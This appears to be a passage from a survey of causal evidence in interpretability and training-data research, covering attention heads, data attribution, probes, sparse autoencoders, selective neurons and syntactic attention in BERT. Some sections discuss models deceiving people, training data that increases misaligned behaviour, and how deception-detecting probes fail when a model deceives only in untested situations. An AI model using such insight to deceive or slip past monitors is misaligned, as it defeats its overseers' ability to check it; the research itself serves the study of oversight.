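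Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that distinguish places where a string breaks the nesting rule from those where it doesn't. They used only ordinary strings, on which the two rules agree. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings, and 68% of the models that followed this rule had such a head. The heads also helped predict which rule a model followed when Li and colleagues took the models' settings into account.

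Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by replacing their attention patterns with uniform ones, which attend equally to every earlier position. Some models had heads that consistently attended to the places where the new strings broke the rule, and these models became worse at following it, as expected. The more common type of head, called sign-matching, attended to the other places on these strings, and models with this type followed the rule *more* closely after the change. Both types were about equally good signs that a model would follow the rule, although the sign-matching heads seem to suppress it. Two other kinds of ablation gave the same pattern of results.

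Comparing seeds can't show that the heads cause the rule, because each seed changes the rest of the network too. The same problem affects the correlation across BERT models with different seeds discussed in a later section. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may form as a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

They argue that a head that reliably accompanies one rule is useful for prediction whether or not it implements that rule, for example when a developer has to choose among models with equal test scores. Similar heads were informative in a second set of 79 models that turned sentences into questions. About 76% of the models with the head used the grammatical rule, although removing the head's attention pattern made almost no difference to their behaviour. But these predictions come from comparing many small models trained on the same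 task. The developer of a single large model has no such population to learn from, and a correlation that holds in one population may not hold in another.

Biderman and colleagues cite this study as one that confirmed a link between a mechanism and a behaviour. The heads predict the behaviour, but the results for sign-matching heads count against the idea that they produce it.

### Forecasting the effect of removing data

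Developers often want to know which training data cause a behaviour. The direct way to find out is to remove some data, retrain the model and compare the results. In data attribution, researchers try to predict the effect without retraining. For example, they might predict that a model's loss on a certain test question would have been 0.02 higher if a certain article had been left out of the training data.

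Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example a weight, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if someone removes the example. The loss on a test question then depends on all these weights, because they affect the whole training run. MAGIC calculates how fast the final loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It does this by working backwards through every step of the training run, using the chain rule from calculus. If I<sub>i</sub> is this rate of change for example i, the forecast for removing a set of examples is:

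predicted change in loss = −(sum of I<sub>i</sub> over the removed examples)

Suppose I is −0.03 for one article and 0.01 for another. The negative value means that more weight on the first article would lower the loss. Removing both articles should change the loss by −(−0.03 + 0.01) = +0.02.

To check their forecasts, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random parts of the training data, retrained the model each time, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. When they removed 1% of a small image classifier's training examples, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. When they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Many earlier methods rely on approximations that work well when the loss has a single valley,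 as it does in simple statistical models but not in neural networks.

The forecasts get worse as more data is removed because they extend a straight line from the original training run. Adding up separate effects can also give the wrong answer when examples overlap. If two articles contain the same fact, removing either may change almost nothing, while removing both makes the model lose it. Random removals are a weak test for this problem because they seldom remove every copy of a fact, so good agreement on them is limited evidence about what would happen if a developer removed all the articles on one topic.

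MAGIC also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights of the examples, which standard training often doesn't. Ilyas and Engstrom could sometimes fix this by training normally for a few hundred steps and applying the method only to the rest, but they then could not attribute anything to the data from those first steps. Each test question also takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. One backward pass can give the influences for any weighted sum of test losses, so they choose a limited number of informative sums and use them to estimate the influences for individual questions. On a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, this gave better estimates than other methods using the same amount of computation.

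The meaning of a forecast depends on whether the seed is fixed. Retraining with a new seed changes the loss even if the data stay the same, and no forecast based on the data can predict that part of the change. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the initial weights and data order fixed, so they estimate an example's effect on one particular model, whereas many earlier methods estimate its average effect across new runs. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two. They can differ because an example that came late in one run may come early in another and have less influence on the finished model. Averaging MAGIC's forecasts over many seeds would estimate the average effect, but it would take correspondingly more compute.

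Data attribution calculates an effect from the training procedure itself, so it does not really use natural variation. The calculation requires the code, the data and the seed. The reason to trust it is that Ilyas and Engstrom compared its forecasts with real training-time interventions.

### Adding text about AI to the training data

Some questions about training data are out of reach for all these methods. The internet has a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or turn against people, and some researchers worry that models learn from it to behave that way. Difference-in-differences would need a period before the model was trained on such text, but developers shuffle the data, so a model is trained on discussions of AI from the first steps. Shuffling makes it easy to study the effect of one text but nearly impossible to study the effect of a topic that is present throughout. Changing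 the seed doesn't help, because it changes the order of the texts but not how many there are. Data attribution would have to predict the effect of removing a large set of closely related documents, which is where its forecasts are least reliable.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) therefore ran an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying how much text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI the training data contained. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, notably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about aligned AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank but did not disappear after post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a model into an assistant.

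Tice and colleagues chose how much of this text each model saw, so the amount can't be a by-product of some other property of the model or its data. Their result is therefore much stronger evidence of a causal effect than a comparison of existing models would be. Repeated runs are still valuable in such experiments, because changing only the seed sometimes changed the scores of Li's bracket models by more than the 36 points between 45% and 9%. Those models were tiny, and large language models may vary much less, but finding out how much they vary requires training several models on each version of the data.

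The measured effect is also specific to the documents that Tice and colleagues added. Adding text about well-behaved AI lowered the figure from 45% to 9%, but this does not establish how much of the original 45% was due to the stories and articles about dangerous AI already in the data. Measuring that would require a comparison with a model trained without them. That comparison would be hard to interpret, because a filter that removes writing about dangerous AI may also remove most of what the model would have learned about AI safety, or about computers in general.

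## Does a structure found in a trained network do any work?

Researchers can find many structures inside a trained network, such as activations that separate nouns from verbs or true statements from false ones, or neurons that respond mostly to pictures of dogs. Some of these structures produce the network's answers, and others are incidental. Over the past decade, researchers have tested many such structures by removing them, changing them or preventing them from forming. Several turned out to matter less than they seemed to, or at a different time.

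### What a probe learns

A network computes its activations from its input, so the activations inevitably carry information about the input. If a layer discards none of that information, anything that can be worked out from a text can also be worked out from the layer's activations. A powerful enough probe with enough examples could learn any such task, even one unrelated to what the network does. For example, if each word's vector identifies the word, a probe could learn to label nouns and verbs by memorising each word's usual part of speech.

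Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success could come from memorising. They trained probes on the language model ELMo to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The model could not have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them correctly only by memorising them.

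| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at parts of speech, but the second is nearly as good at arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. The control task can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first, at 96.6%, but the gap between its part-of-speech accuracy and its control-task accuracy was larger, at 31.4 points. The first layer may have its small advantage only because words are easier to identify from it.

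*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. A probe therefore does best on the control task by memorising each word's label, which is not the best strategy for the real task, so the two accuracies are not quite comparable.

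More recent controls target the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might have learned only to recognise the position. To test this, the paper trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. It scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. All 50 real probes at the main layers scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

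A probe that passes such a test has read something from the activations. Whether the network also reads it is a separate matter.

### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this in BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
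2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every activation vector.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model predict words from the stripped activations.

Any large change to the activations might do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly in this setting.

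| Property | Probe accuracy (and accuracy of always guessing the most common label) | Words predicted after removing the property | Words predicted after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |
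| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could read where phrases start and end from BERT's vectors, but removing this information did no harm. Removing information about parts of speech did far more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the evidence for this is weaker, because removing that information took out 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions was almost as damaging.

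Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was practically uncorrelated with how much the model depended on the property. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are uncorrelated in general, but they are enough to show that probe accuracy is not a reliable measure of importance.

The result for phrases also covers only the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used the information earlier. The table describes sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. This small difference suggests that the model makes some use of phrase boundaries. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later layer could still use the same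 information in another form.

### Reading and steering recent models

The same question now comes up about probes for safety. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into features. They ranked these features first by how closely each lines up with the direction the probe reads, and then by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False".

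Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%. The features that ranked highly only for the probe affected the probe's reading much more than the model's answers.

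This comparison favours the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. When they chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%. The more informative result is that features the probe relies on heavily had so little effect on answers, even though the probe's direction as a whole does affect the model. Ablating the shared features did not make the model more honest. Of the 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct.

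A direction can matter to a network without being useful for correcting its errors. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried steering the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations as it ran. None of 29 versions improved the model's accuracy on 1,273 questions, although the same code changed how often the model refused requests.

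The model uses this direction even though steering along it failed. Erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference. Liu thinks the signal for these errors overlaps with information the model needs to answer at all, so changing one disturbs the other.

Steering can also fail because of how the test is set up. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe classified statements as true or false with perfect accuracy, but pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction did not change how often the model told a rival the truth. Without steering, the model never told the rival the truth, so the test could only have detected an increase, and the pushes were at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation vector.

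Activations can also influence a model's answer when probes can barely decode the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations for image patches containing objects affected the answer, but probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, probes decoded the count easily from the same patches, but changing them no longer affected the answer, apparently because the model had already moved the information elsewhere. Someone who used probes to choose where to intervene would have picked the wrong layers.

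*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images. A probe on the whole activation vector was so accurate at every layer that its accuracy didn't show where to intervene. A probe restricted to a single direction was perfectly accurate at layer 5, where changing that direction had the largest effect. But it also worked well in most of the first 16 layers, so it could only narrow the search.

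### Comparing with networks that have learned nothing

Another way to test a method is to apply it to a network with random weights. If the method finds similar structure there, its results on the trained network are not evidence of anything the network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with sparse autoencoders. Researchers often judge an autoencoder's features by whether a language model can describe them. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation, such as "words about the law". A model is then given texts with some words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on the marked words. If its judgments are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

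Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest.

Random networks can score well because they still give each word a consistent vector. An autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "serendipitous", and the explanation "the word serendipitous" will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, scores fell almost to chance.

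Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens each feature was active on. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas, while in random models they were still active on only a few. The usual scores missed this difference, so a high score does not show that a feature is part of what the model learned. However, the study does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

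Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the direction of each feature was random and fixed. In another, each direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point, and in a third, the researchers fixed the weights that decide when a feature is active. These versions scored almost as well as ordinary autoencoders:

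| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding single features that match a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model through its features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most surprising because editing is an intervention, yet it can succeed even if the autoencoder has not found the units in which the model computes. These autoencoders had more than 70,000 features for vectors of about 2,300 numbers, so even random directions may offer enough choice to build a useful edit. Successful edits show that the activations at that layer matter, but several ways of dividing them into features may allow such edits.

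Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The partly random versions still learned everything that wasn't fixed, so they are a less extreme comparison than a random network. But a feature's label is not yet justified if the feature does no better than those from the partly random versions.

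### Scoring the same explanations by observation and by intervention

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested these explanations both by recording the neurons' activity and by changing it.

The first test used 300 explanations sampled from those that GPT-4 had rated most highly. If a neuron's explanation is "days of the week", the neuron should be active on every day of the week and on nothing else. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases where they should have been, and only 50% of the cases where they were active matched the explanations. The neuron for "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

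The original ratings missed such errors because they used only ten texts per neuron, five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will reveal the mistake.

In the second test, Huang and colleagues patched groups of neurons that were supposed to stand for the same concept. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers tried tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, and chose which neurons to patch by the explanations, by how closely each neuron's activity tracked the relevant words, or at random.

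Choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations was no better than choosing at random, except for numbers. Choosing by correlation was much better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the relevant words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect of patching them all. Patching therefore showed that a simple observational method was a good guide to which neurons mattered and that a more elaborate one was not.

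Huang and colleagues found no task where patching a single neuron changed the answer. This is evidence against explaining the model one neuron at a time, but it doesn't prove that each neuron is useless, because they tested only a few tasks and other neurons may carry the same information.

### The case of class-selective neurons

Networks that classify images usually contain neurons that respond mostly to one class, such as a breed of dog. Three studies have tested whether the network uses these neurons to recognise that class, and the last of them looked at different stages of training.

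All three use a selectivity index, which has nothing to do with the selectivity of a probe. Let μ<sub>max</sub> be a neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ<sub>rest</sub> its average on all the other classes. Then:

selectivity = (μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>)

The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A neuron that averages 3 on Dalmatians and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that carries a little information about many classes can have a low score, so the index does not measure how informative a neuron is.

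Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated neurons one at a time in three trained image classifiers. In the smallest, a neuron's selectivity was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removing it (0.095). In a network trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. In a large network trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, removing selective neurons was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that selectivity might even be bad for a network, but they left this open.

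Ablating single neurons could not show whether the networks had needed to learn selective neurons, because other neurons may do the same job and the rest of the network had developed with the selective ones in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They set the loss to the usual classification error minus α times the average selectivity, which penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. They trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting of α.

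| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | About 10 times lower | About 1 point lower |

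Training under the penalty could have preserved the selective signal by spreading it over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combination and found that it also became less selective as they increased the penalty, except in the last two layers they examined.

The paper's title is stronger than these results support. Suppressing selectivity improved accuracy in only one of the three networks, and only up to a point. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three, so more selectivity than a network normally learns is harmful. But the normal amount is mostly unnecessary, which raises the question of why networks learn it.

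*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracks class selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trains on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through all the images. During the first epoch, selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's main blocks of layers. It then fell over the next few epochs and levelled off in the first three blocks, but stayed high in the last.

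They then ablated neurons at different epochs, starting with the most selective. In the first and third blocks, this did more damage early in training than later. In the second block, the trend was less clear. But in all three blocks, ablating neurons in random order did more damage at every epoch, so the selective neurons were never the most important. In the last block, ablating the most selective neurons first did more damage than random ablation throughout training. That makes sense, because the final layers have to separate the classes to predict one.

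Finally, Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the first three blocks during different periods of training, using a much stronger penalty than Leavitt and Morcos could apply without serious damage:

| When the penalty applied | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From the start, and never lifted | Much lower, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | About the same |
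| Only for the first four epochs | Lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |

They conclude that the network needs selective neurons in the first three blocks only briefly, and that those in the finished network are vestigial. They speculate that the whole network is nearly linear at first, so the last layers can use a crude classification from earlier ones. In support, they found that activations in early and late layers were much more similar during the first epochs than afterwards.

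The experiments support part of that conclusion, since the first two rows of the table differ only in whether the network had one epoch without the penalty at the start. But the third row shows that the network did not need early selectivity if the penalty was later removed. Either it needed a selective period and had it late, or the penalty had been slowing it down for a reason unrelated to selectivity.

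The second possibility is plausible because the penalty was large. With α at −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, while an untrained network's error on 1,000 classes is only about log 1,000, or 6.9. The penalty on selectivity would therefore have influenced training nearly as much as the error in recognising images. With α at −1, starting the penalty at epoch 0 made little difference, which agrees with Leavitt and Morcos. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help show whether the loss of selectivity itself caused the harm. Smaller networks of the same type gave similar results, but the same may not hold for language models.

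### Does a monitor need a cause?

In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for "pragmatic interpretability". Joshi and colleagues describe this as choosing measurable targets and improving methods against them, instead of aiming to explain a model's behaviour through its internals.

On this view, much of the evidence above is irrelevant to some uses of a probe. A developer might want a probe to flag answers that are likely to be wrong or deceptive so that a person can check them. The probe only has to predict which answers those are, whether or not the activations it reads affect the answer. In the bracket-judging models described earlier, for example, attention heads that seemed to work against the nesting rule were still a good sign that a model would follow it.

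Liu's medical study supports this view up to a point. Steering could not correct the model's errors, but a probe trained to predict whether an answer was correct could help decide which answers to withhold. The probe's AUROC was 0.716 on held-out examples, and it did better than five other uncertainty measures that also need only one answer from the model. Measuring agreement among ten answers did better still, with an AUROC of 0.804, but takes about ten times as much computation.

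The reply, which Joshi and colleagues make about interpretability methods in general, is that a correlation may disappear when conditions change. The snow and fur networks show what is at stake. In both, a monitor that reads h predicts the output correctly 90% of the time. In network 1 that is because snow and fur usually appear together, and in network 2 it is because h drives the output unless another input flips it. Here is how the monitor would do on new sets of photographs:

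| Photographs | Accuracy in network 1 | Accuracy in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 90% | 90% |
| Snow and fur no longer go together | 50% | 90% |
| The flipping input appears in 40% of pictures instead of 10% | 90% | 60% |

Reading a cause protects the monitor against one kind of change but not the other. The developer needs to know how each network works to tell which changes to worry about.

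Recent probes have had mixed success on new data. On a separate set of test questions, the AUROC of Liu's correctness probe fell from 0.716 to 0.610. It still beat the other one-answer measures, but none of those exceeded 0.569, which is not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Liu attributes most of the fall to a different temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are and that developers might readily change. Liu's probe for errors after long reasoning, trained on medical questions, also did better than chance on science and mathematics questions, but its balanced accuracy was only 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on those subjects reached 70%.

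*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that a probe for truth, trained only on conversations in which the model was cooperating with an ally, failed completely at some layers when the model was talking to a rival. If a model always tells allies the truth, a probe trained on those conversations can learn either whether a statement is true or what the model is about to say, because the two always match. They no longer always match when the model talks to a rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation identified the truth perfectly.

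That repair supports the pragmatic view, because it needed better training data but no account of how the model uses the information. But the developer must already know that the model behaves differently with rivals and have examples of it doing so. If a model deceives people only in situations nobody has thought to test, the developer would have no such examples to train on.

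## Does appearing first show that a later skill depends on it?

The attention heads in Saphra's example grid link words by grammatical relation. They form partway through BERT's training, and soon afterwards BERT gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The skill may depend on the heads, or both may have a common cause. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen, Saphra and others tried to find out by altering BERT's training so that the heads formed early, late or not at all.

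### Heads that follow grammatical links

Linguists often describe a sentence as a set of links between each word and the word it depends on, called its parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of both "bird" and "nests" is "builds".

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues searched for these links in BERT's 144 attention heads. A head gives each pair of words a weight, which sets how much one word contributes to the other's new vector. For most relations, they took the word with the largest weight as the head's prediction of the parent. A head that always attends to the next word would often pick the parent by accident, so they also scored a rule that always chooses the word at a fixed distance.

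| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| "The" or similar word to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object to verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Adjective to noun | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Subject to verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies, as in "football match" | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Different heads were good at different relations, and no head was good at all of them. Angelica Chen and her co-authors call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. They measure it with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS). They choose the best head for each relation, then calculate the share of words that these heads link to the right parent.

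The researchers measure grammatical skill with BLiMP, which has 67 tests of 1,000 sentence pairs each. In each pair, only one sentence is grammatical, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The researchers hide each word of a sentence in turn, record the log-probability that BERT assigns to it, and add these up. BERT gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence has the higher total, so guessing would score 0.5.

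### Pruned heads and 25 seeds

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed attention heads from transformer translation models. They put a gate on each of the 48 heads in the part of the model that reads the English sentence, then trained the model further with a penalty on the number of open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score (similarity to human translations, out of 100) by only 0.15 points. The last heads to be removed were those with recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or to a verb's object.

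Saphra counts this as causal evidence about a finished model. It is less direct than an ablation because the surrounding weights kept training while the gates closed. When few heads were left, some that had attended to adjacent words began to follow grammatical links as well. This suggests that the translation models depended more on following these links than on any particular head.

Voita and colleagues also trained a model from scratch with the same 26 heads that remained after they pruned a 144-head model. It scored 28.41, compared with 28.90 for the pruned model and 29.6 for the full one. Extra heads may therefore help a model learn even if it can later do without them. The difference between the two 26-head models is small, though, and the pruned one had also trained for longer.

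*Sudden Drops in the Loss* tests for a correlation across the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT trained with different seeds. If grammatical skill depends on the heads, we might expect copies with a higher UAS to do better on BLiMP. The paper finds no significant correlation between UAS and either BLiMP or the loss. Its R² values, −317 and −2821, can't describe a straight line fitted to the data, for which R² is between 0 and 1, so the evidence is the scatter of the points rather than these numbers. With 25 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 would not have been statistically significant.

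Saphra suggests that different seeds may not change the structure enough to affect behaviour. Vitamin C prevents scurvy, but among people who all eat plenty of fruit, those who eat the most are no better protected than the rest. Similarly, if BERT needs only a certain amount of the structure and all 25 copies have at least that much, UAS will not predict skill even if the skill depends completely on the structure.

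Models from different families vary more. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained probes to recover grammatical links from the activations of 32 models, then compared the probes' accuracy with the models' BLiMP scores. None of the three types of probe significantly predicted the overall score. Among BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, the correlation was significant only for the agreement of words like "themselves" with whatever they refer to.

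Even that correlation may be spurious. A model with generally better activations might do better on both the probe and BLiMP, so Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe on the similarity of word meanings, which should have nothing to do with grammar. This control probe significantly predicted scores on irregular word forms. The study tested probes on activations, not attention heads, so it isn't a direct test of the structure in BERT. But it shows that the missing correlation is not unique to the MultiBERTs.

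### The order of events in training

When Angelica Chen and her co-authors retrained BERT with three seeds, UAS jumped at about step 20,000 in every run. The loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. BLiMP scores rose sharply just after UAS had levelled off.

The researchers dated each jump to the point where the curve bends upwards most. If a score is 0.20 at step 15,000, 0.22 at step 20,000 and 0.40 at step 25,000, it gains 0.02 before step 20,000 and 0.18 after it, so the bend there is 0.16. The jumps remained when the researchers used measures that give partial credit, such as the weight a head puts on the right word, so they are not just a result of counting each answer as right or wrong.

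Five of the MultiBERTs come with intermediate checkpoints, but these are too far apart to confirm the order. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, looked for the same order in models that predict the next word. In Pythia models, UAS jumped after about 512 million tokens, and BLiMP scores rose immediately afterwards. In small GPT-2 models, BLiMP scores began rising at about 4 million tokens, paused at 32–64 million, when the structure formed, and then rose again. Unless UAS missed an early form of the structure, some of the skill in the GPT-2 models did not depend on it.

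*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, a study of small transformers learning algorithmic tasks, gives some independent reason to expect later skills to depend on attention patterns. It identifies the slow learning of these patterns as a key bottleneck before sudden improvements. Still, a common cause could have produced the same order in all three unaltered BERT runs.

### Rewarding and penalising the structure

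To separate these explanations, the researchers added a term to BERT's loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of γ over all pairs of grammatically linked words)

An automatic parser supplied the links between words. For each linked pair, γ is the largest attention weight any head gives from the first word to the second, plus the largest any head gives from the second to the first. If these are 0.8 and 0.6 for "nests" and "builds", γ is 1.4. Training penalises attention between linked words when λ is positive and rewards it when λ is negative. With λ at 0.001, a long text with 400 links like this one would add 0.56 to a loss of around 2.

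The researchers trained three models for each setting. In some, they applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps.

| Training | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
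| Structure penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Under the constant penalty, UAS never jumped and BLiMP scores stayed low. Under the reward, both jumped earlier than usual. The researchers also report that when they changed the time of the UAS jump by removing the penalty at different points, BLiMP still jumped afterward. These results are much better evidence of dependence than the order in ordinary runs, because a common cause unaffected by the penalty would have produced the skill at the usual time.

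The rewarded models help rule out another explanation, that the penalty simply made BERT worse at everything. They had the highest loss and did worst on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (0.59, compared with 0.74 for ordinary BERT), yet their BLiMP scores did not fall. A model can thus get much worse at predicting words without getting worse at grammar. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the reward gave those models information about grammar from the parser that ordinary BERT never receives, and this may have made up for damage elsewhere.

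At step 100,000, the rewarded models also scored no higher on BLiMP than ordinary ones. That fits the idea that BERT needs only a certain amount of the structure, and helps explain why UAS and BLiMP were uncorrelated across seeds.

Three models per setting is a small sample, and the gap between 0.74 and 0.67 is only about twice its standard error. By step 300,000 the gap had grown to 0.13, but the scores had also become more variable.

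### Why brief suppression helped

Surprisingly, the best models at step 100,000 were those in which the researchers had held the structure back at first. They explain this by saying that the structure competes with another way of predicting words. In models trained under the constant penalty, the loss began to drop at around step 6,000 instead of the usual 20,000. These models got better at using long stretches of context before short ones, and they put less of their attention on the nearest words. They may have been relying more on the general topic of a passage than on how its words fit together.

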